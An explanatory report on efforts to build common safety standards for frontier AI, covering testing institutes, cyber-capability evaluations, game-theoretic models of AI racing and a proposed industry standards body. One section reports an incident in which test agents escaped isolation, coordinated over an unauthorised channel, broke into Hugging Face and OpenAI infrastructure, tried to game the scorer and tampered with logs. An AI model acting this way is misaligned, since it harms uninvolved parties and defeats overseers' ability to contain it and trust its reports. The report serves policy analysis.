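# International cooperation on standards for frontier AI as systems approach general intelligence

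## Frontier AI, general intelligence and what a standard is

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few competing companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and a model at the frontier one year is usually behind it the next. Several leaders of these companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, within years. In 2026 the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic published plans for safety rules that would apply to every company at the frontier, and OpenAI published its own. Other companies, governments and researchers dispute whether common rules are wise. Those who want them disagree about who should write them and how binding they should be.

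Part of the disagreement arises because people use the same terms differently. Some use "standard" to mean a way of running a test, while others mean a requirement that a product must meet before it can be sold. "AGI" has no agreed meaning, even among the people who say they are about to build it.

### The capability words

Any rule for frontier AI has to define which models count as frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would include models that pass thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI, and have a standards body keep the set up to date. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would set the threshold by compute, the computing power used to train a model. A company can know before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, but that threshold would miss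 a small model that turned out to be dangerous. Benchmarks would identify the small model, though only after somebody had built and tested it.

Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". This is a demanding definition, because a system that lacks even one of those capabilities doesn't meet it. Amodei prefers the term "Powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His description is about how much expert work the datacenter could do, and it leaves open whether each copy of the AI has every capability the brain has. Forecasters need a definition they can eventually check, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, has used one based on occupations. It requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

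These definitions can give different answers for the same system. Suppose a system does original biology and mathematics as well as the best scientists, runs in a million copies, and is a mediocre negotiator. It would arguably meet Amodei's description of a country of geniuses. It would fail the occupational test, because good diplomats still negotiate better, and whether it met Hassabis's definition would depend on why it negotiates badly. An agreement that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore have no clear starting date, and its signatories would have reason to argue over one. This is a practical argument for capability thresholds, which are measured levels of one particular ability at which additional safeguards are required.

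Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people in most fields, which remains hypothetical. The US government now uses the term much more broadly. In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which is the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A program that recommends films meets that definition, so a reader cannot infer from "SI" in an American document that the system is especially capable.

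Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI said it had built, by its own metrics, an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Two weeks later, the company wrote in its proposal on standards that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", as quoted in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). Both claims can be true because RSI comes in degrees, and the "intern" still needs human direction. OpenAI says it worries that people could lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understand.

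### One test, four uses

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built a simulated corporate network, named "The Last Ones", to test how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. The model has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

A test becomes a **technical standard** once laboratories agree to run it and report on it in the same way. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models had a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and scores kept rising towards that limit. A company that stopped at 10 million tokens would understate its model's capabilities, even if it reported its results honestly. A standard would fix the budget, the number of attempts, what counts as success,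 and whether the model's safeguards are on or off, so that two laboratories in different countries could compare results. A law, contract or membership rule would still be needed to require anyone to run the test or to attach consequences to a bad result.

Testers can share a method without sharing the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. The developers withhold the questions because models can learn a widely circulated test and then score well on it without being any safer. But secrecy about the method hinders a common standard, since other countries can hardly adopt a method they have not seen. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models but, according to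 Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, disclosed neither the document nor the metrics.

A **safety requirement** attaches a duty to the test, usually with a pass mark. A law might forbid a company to release any model that completes the simulated attack in more than one of ten attempts, unless its safeguards reliably block the attempt. Someone has to choose that limit by judging how much risk is tolerable, and the engineers who built the simulated network have no special authority to do so. Requirements can also be weaker. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's blueprint would oblige developers of the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation, but the evaluators' role would be "not to approve or block deployments".

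A **licence** requires an authority to check a model and approve it before release. Under an ordinary requirement, the company can check its own model against the pass mark, release it, and answer for the consequences if it was wrong. Hassabis's proposal would start with companies voluntarily sharing models up to 30 days before release and could later make passing the assessment a condition of deployment in the United States, which would effectively be a licence. Amodei wants government to have the power to block or reverse a release, which is closer to a veto than a permit but gives officials much the same control over the product. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that its own proposed standards "would not be licenses"; each national government would decide whether to write them into its law.

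A **readiness measure** covers what to do when danger appears, whether or not anyone plans to release the model. The cyberattack test could serve as an alarm. If a model completes the hardest version unaided, or starts attacking things outside the simulation, the developer would stop the run and call a named official, who might then call a counterpart abroad. In October, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices of this kind, which include shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming containment before work resumes, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A state that rejects licensing outright could still want such a call. The call requires some technical standard, because the person receiving it has to know what the caller means by "serious". OpenAI has suggested common severity levels for incidents for this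 purpose.

Opponents of licensing sometimes treat a proposal for standards as the first step towards it, and in some cases they are right. Hassabis says he wants the voluntary stage to lead to a compulsory one, whereas OpenAI presents technical standards as an alternative to prior approval. The same test could be used under a voluntary scheme or as a condition of approval.

### Who runs the tests now

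The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023, is a directorate of the British science ministry. It tests frontier models, often before their release, and about ten other countries have set up similar bodies. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that relying on companies' goodwill has left its access under threat. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" and offers instead to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards.

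The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported at the time that its main tasks stayed roughly the same. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though company plans published before the change use the older name. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, who often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the models' underlying ability. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding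 Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Those are substantial duties for a small office. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story América TeVé ran in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, that the centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent director, and members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. If that is right, it matters for international standards, because other governments would have to trust that the centre's findings had not gone through political officials first.

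### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In tests by UK AISI, it completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a level of difficulty no model could manage a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

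Amodei wrote that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI is now a tool of national strategic consequence. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test did not show whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, although the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. On 1 December it announced that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra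 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulation, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The simulation again had no human defence team, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the day before the announcement that the world was at a "tipping point" on AI and promised to put the issue at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, hoping for a global agreement.

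In July, OpenAI's models attacked a real company during a difficult hacking test. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents got online, communicated through an unauthorised channel, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data there and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

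At OpenAI's request, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack lasting several days. According to figures from that report cited in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

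The investigators found no sign that the agents wanted to do damage for its own sake; they were trying to cheat. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a way to produce the test's answers within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept them, and even attempted to tamper with logs. OpenAI adds that the agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so the effort gained them nothing. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review took a similar view of the motive, saying in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

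A harmless motive is only moderately reassuring, because the break-in happened anyway. One of the investigators, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot", and OpenAI used the same phrase. OpenAI limited the outside inquiry to 7 to 13 July. This excluded the preceding weeks, when the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to its own technical report as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

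The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a licence required only at release would not have covered it. A duty to report agents that escape their test environment could have applied much earlier, in late May, when an OpenAI team first noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access.

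## The case for common standards: competition rewards haste

In July, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no say over its safeguards, but it bore part of the damage. Economists call harm to people outside a decision a negative externality. A more capable model could cause much greater harm of this kind, and borders would do little to contain it, since an attacker can use a model built in California against a hospital in Poland as easily as against one in Oregon.

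Harm from a frontier model spreads widely, but the developer that slows down to prevent it bears the competitive disadvantage itself. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". It also says it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI does not quantify the effect on its business, and it would benefit if its rivals slowed down too, but other advocates of coordination make some version of the same argument.

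Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that in most industries customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make products safe. These incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't tell how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Courts can't make a company pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing when the harm becomes catastrophic. Regulators have trouble measuring the risk, and a company that dislikes a national rule can often move. Competition weakens these incentives further, because a rival may get ahead while a company is still testing.

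### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful or hasty with their next model. The numbers below stand for what each outcome is worth to a developer, in profit or anything else it cares about.

| | Second developer careful | Second developer hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer careful** | 3 each | 1 for the first, 4 for the second |
| **First developer hasty** | 4 for the first, 1 for the second | 2 each |

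If the first developer expects its rival to be careful, it gets 3 points for care and 4 for haste. If it expects its rival to be hasty, it gets 1 for care and 2 for haste. Haste is better by one point in both cases, so the developer doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by hurrying.

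Under a standard that binds both developers, an inspector detects haste with probability p and imposes a penalty F. Haste then earns an average of 4 − pF against a careful rival and 2 − pF against a hasty one. Care earns 3 and 1 in the same cases, so it is the better choice in both once pF exceeds 1. With a detection probability of 0.6 and a penalty of 2, pF is 1.2, and haste earns only 2.8 and 0.8. Both developers therefore choose care and earn 3 each. A self-interested developer thus has a reason to support a rule that restrains it, as long as the rule also restrains its rival.

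A heavier penalty can make up for weak inspection, but only to a point. If inspectors catch one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, more than twice a developer's highest possible payoff in the game. A company might be unable to pay that, and a member of a voluntary scheme would leave. Inspectors can also penalise careful developers by mistake. If they do so with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1, and a q of 0.2 is enough to make haste the better choice again in this example.

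The standard also has to apply to both developers. If only the first faces inspection, it chooses care and earns 1 while its rival earns 4. This is the reasoning behind the objection that limits on American companies would help China.

The problem becomes much easier if the reward for hurrying past a careful rival falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because the developer's managers believe that a disaster would ruin them too. Care is now the better reply to a careful rival (3 against 2.5), while haste is still the better reply to a hasty one (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability t, it can expect to earn 1 + 2t by being careful and 2 + 0.5t by being hasty, so care is the better choice once t exceeds two thirds. Trustworthy information that the rival is being careful is therefore enough to make care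 worthwhile, without any fines.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which game the companies are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he "would prefer that". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But the remarks fit the prisoner's dilemma equally well, because both developers in that game also prefer payoffs of 3 each to 2 each. The games differ in whether a company would keep an agreement if it could cheat unnoticed, and a chief executive is unlikely to say publicly that his company would cheat. Amodei did add that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, which suggests he thinks reassurance alone would not be enough.

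### More rivals, more enmity, more knowledge

In practice there are more than two developers, and each chooses how careful to be from a range of options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

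Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If one team succeeds, the others each get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n. This gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

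Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by cutting corners. It also falls as enmity between teams increases. Safety rises with μ, because a high μ means that skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the exercise for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

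| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When all capabilities are public, a leader far ahead of the runner-up can take full precautions, but one with a close rival cuts them to stay ahead.

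There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the best of many teams is probably capable enough that it doesn't need to take risks.

This result complicates the case for a common standard, because most such schemes involve developers disclosing what their models can do. OpenAI has already published its perplexity figures, which measure how well its models predict text, even though they are competitively sensitive. In this model of competition, however, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. A team can therefore use news about a rival's capability only to decide how much risk it needs to take.

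### When developers can respond

Askell and her co-authors point out that cooperation is easier in a real race because it unfolds over many rounds. In the two-developer game, suppose each developer is careful until the other is hasty, and then is hasty in every later round. A developer that cheats gains one point now (4 instead of 3) but loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). Both will stay careful if each gives the next round at least half the weight it gives the present one. But a developer that expects its next model to win the race outright has no later losses to weigh against the gain. Askell and her co-authors therefore worry that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single game, which would weaken the reasons to cooperate.

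They list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate. One is trust that others will cooperate too. The other four correspond to numbers in the first table: a high payoff when everyone is careful (the 3), a small loss for a company that is careful alone (the 1), a small gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 4), and a bad result for everyone when all are hasty (the 2). A fine lowers the payoffs from haste. Joint safety research raises the payoff from being careful alone, because a company that can use shared solutions loses less time. Opening a laboratory to outsiders builds trust, though the authors warn that full openness could release dangerous systems or private data.

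They also recommend correcting false beliefs about how far rivals' interests diverge, and rewarding companies that keep to high standards. Companies could still compete on everything except how much they invest in safety.

In two recent models, firms can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes one in which two firms that care only about profits choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI outruns safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on how large that risk is compared with the gain from getting ahead.

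- At low risk the firms race, and no lasting joint slowdown holds.
- At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up) are stable. A firm that expects its rival to race will race as well, even though both would do better by pacing.
- At high risk pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

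In a numerical example at intermediate risk, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.345 per unit of its starting profit if it races too, and 0.340 if it slows down for a while. The difference is small, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race.

Hidden models make pacing harder to sustain. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and by the time its rivals notice that it has sped up, it has a lead they cannot undo. At intermediate risk, pacing generally survives only if rivals notice soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain from an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access who would report internal progress before release. Knowing a rival's capabilities can thus reduce the danger when firms can respond to what they learn.

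Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival may be of a type that never stops. Quick news makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop, and if both wait, neither stops. In one example, a firm gives its rival about a one-in-twelve chance of being reasonable. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, reasonable firms can still both stop at the outset. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, they prefer to wait for confirmation, and neither ever stops. If it is faster still, one firm can benefit from stopping first and letting the other follow. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low enough, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.

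In both models, firms respond only to risks to themselves. Suppose an AI system could help someone start an epidemic far away without hurting its developer's profits. The developer would behave as if the risk were low, and no amount of transparency between companies would slow it down. The argument for penalties, rather than information alone, is therefore strongest for harms that companies have little reason to fear for themselves.

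### Which assumptions carry the argument

Most of the argument assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are settled. In many markets, late arrivals have done better. If leading is worth little in AI, the 4 in the first table shrinks, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes the easier game or disappears.

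Customers can also reward safety. If they pay a premium m for a careful developer's product, care is more profitable than haste once m + pF exceeds 1, so a premium of 0.5 halves the penalty a standard needs. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but they don't routinely compete by cutting safety. According to the 2019 paper, the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize them for failures. That supports the idea that rules can work, but it also shows that a new global body isn't the only way to supply them.

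OpenAI's pause in September is evidence against the simplest version of the race, the first game, in which no developer would ever be careful alone. OpenAI stopped without any agreement binding its competitors. Its agents had broken into another company two months earlier, so reputation, fear of lawsuits or concern about what it was building may have outweighed the lost time. Companies do have an incentive to hurry, but they don't always act on it.

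Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and deny that racing is in a developer's own interest. They accept that the usual argument for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma but dispute the payoffs, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller rewards than its supporters think. If they are right, a developer should slow down whatever its rival does. That strengthens the case for caution but weakens the case for enforcement, because the main obstacle would be mistaken beliefs, which good arguments could correct without fines.

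People may race even when the payoffs don't require it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes pairs of participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a risk that accumulated to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' unsafe choices followed from their early habits, their opponent's behaviour, their fear of falling behind and their attitudes to risk.

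The risk in this experiment fell only on those who took it, as it does in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly. People might behave differently if a disaster also hit those who were careful, since being careful protects them less when a rival can cause the same disaster. The experiment is better evidence that competition unsettles people than that it would lead companies to catastrophe.

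The two-player models probably understate how hard agreement would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could build a frontier model, so far fewer parties matter. But if one reckless developer could cause a disaster, the least cautious developer capable of building such a model may determine the outcome for all the others.

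### When a common standard could be worse than none

A standard that is too easy to meet can remove an existing incentive to be careful. Suppose customers can tell which developer is careful and pay it a premium of 1.5. Even without a standard, a developer then earns more by being careful than by being hasty: 4.5 rather than 4 if its rival is careful, and 2.5 rather than 2 if its rival is hasty. But if a hasty developer can also obtain a new certificate, and customers trust the certificate and stop looking further, the premium disappears and haste again earns more. The risk with a demanding standard is different, because established companies can afford to comply but newcomers can't.

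A common standard can also spread a single mistake. Suppose three developers each design their own test for some danger, and each test has an independent 10% chance of missing it. The chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand, while the chance that at least one does is 27%. If all three rely on one common test of the same quality, both figures become 10%. The common test is therefore worse if one developer can keep the world safe by noticing the danger and warning the rest, but better if a single dangerous release would cause disaster, which is the case that worries most advocates of standards.

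Developers could get most of both benefits by running a common minimum test alongside their own and acting on an alarm from any test. The danger would then go undetected only if every test missed it. These figures assume that the tests are independent, but real tests share methods and blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller.

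## Hassabis's proposal: an industry-funded standards body under government oversight

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body that would run a common set of tests on every frontier model. He argued that intense commercial and geopolitical competition is advancing the technology faster than anyone's understanding of it. The body would get most of its funding from the AI industry and operate under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to download.

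### From voluntary review to a condition of sale

The body would first choose benchmarks and set thresholds for them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Model", and any organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research. He expects companies to want the title for its prestige. That may hold while the title imposes few burdens, but if it later brought a compulsory test, a company whose model was near the threshold would have a reason to score just below it.

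At first, labs would voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. In Hassabis's wording 30 days is the maximum, so a lab that shared its model three days before release would still be taking part. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) instead describes the period as "at least 30 days". Assessors would measure models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. They would test agents for attempts to get around safeguards and for signs of deception. They would also check that developers followed practices such as watermarking AI-generated images and having models show their reasoning in readable text.

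Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first and replacing any that models have outgrown. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would grow by a little over half between quarterly updates but almost sixfold between annual ones. Labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would build its own "held-out" tests, which it would keep from the labs. Outside auditors would help with assessments and design new ones, which might reduce the danger of everyone relying on a single faulty test.

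Once the assessment had proved effective and robust, a developer would have to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the United States. The body could tighten the rules if the risks grew, and could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Hassabis doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or who would order it. Apart from the recommended practices, a slowdown is the only part of the plan that would affect a model its developer didn't plan to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

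The framework could apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. This would spare small developers the cost of testing, but it could also exempt dangerous models, depending on how the body updates the thresholds. If the thresholds rise with the best models, a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack in 2026 might be exempt by 2028 despite being just as dangerous. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but would subject more developers to the rules every year.

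### FINRA and its record

Hassabis wants the body to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA gets most of its money from its members, writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reviews its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. An AI body with similar powers would therefore need either oversight by a financial regulator or a new law.

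Compulsory membership gives FINRA much of its power. A brokerage that left could no longer do business with the public, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body and go on selling its models. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it does not depend on any one of them. If three AI companies funded a standards body equally, it would lose a third of its income if one of them left.

Even so, critics think FINRA is lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the brokerages that fund it rather than individual investors, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the two-developer game, this corresponds to a penalty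 too small to make care worthwhile even when inspectors catch every offence.

SLCG Economic Consulting studied the first year of a newer FINRA power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. FINRA labeled no firms that year, but SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it is not neutral, and it relied on public information that may be incomplete. One year is also a short trial. Still, FINRA had the power and public grounds to consider using it, which suggests that giving an AI standards body strong powers would not ensure that it used them.

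### Who pays, who is bound and who is left out

FINRA's record is directly relevant to the most common objection to Hassabis's plan, that companies should not fund their own regulator. Nader Henein, a Gartner analyst, told the trade publication CIO that "self-regulation is not viable" because it creates conflicts of interest. Another analyst, Carmi Levy, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead.

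Hassabis argues for industry funding on practical grounds. Frontier testing requires highly paid specialists and a great deal of computing power, and the US government's own testing centre has a budget of only $10 million a year. A law could keep the companies from controlling the body by setting their contributions, so that none could withhold money after a bad result, and by requiring most board members to have no ties to the labs. Hassabis says the board should include independent experts, but he doesn't say how many or who would appoint them. Whether his proposal answers the conflict-of-interest objection depends largely on those details.

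Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who is now scientific director of the safety research organisation LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but said the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, along with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis writes that formal requirements could follow "quickly" once the tests have proved reliable. There is good reason to wait, since a flawed compulsory test could keep safe models off the market or give official approval to a dangerous one. But Hassabis sets no date and doesn't define success or say who would judge it, so companies could delay the compulsory stage indefinitely by disputing the tests. One remedy would be to set a date on which the tests become binding unless the overseeing agency finds them unreliable.

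Kahn points out that a government could develop a powerful model for its military and never offer it to American customers. A rule about access to the US market would not cover that model, even though it could endanger people everywhere. A roadmap would not solve this problem, and Hassabis has no specific answer to it, though he hopes the American body will prompt other countries to agree on how to manage the most serious risks.

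### How a US body could set an international standard

The body would have some influence abroad, because a Chinese or French company that wanted American customers would have to pass the same test as Google. Other governments might then rely on the results. Kahn compares this to the way many medicines regulators rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. A government could accept the body's measurements and still set a stricter pass mark or larger fines than the US.

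For that to happen, other governments would have to trust the body, and many have said they want something different. In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding international government oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. In November, Australia announced that it would legislate its own mandatory standards and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Under the plan described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. An American body might be able to conduct some of those evaluations, but Australia would still control enforcement.

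### From a White House draft to a company project

The proposal quickly won support from people who rarely agree about AI. Kahn lists endorsements from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes anything like licensing, but he saw merit in the proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body under the SEC and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

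That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

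OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

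SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. In late September the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. According to 李, some members doubted that the US government's testing centre had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work, but they had not settled how to divide the testing. Stan notes that the plan didn't specify SAFA's enforcement powers.

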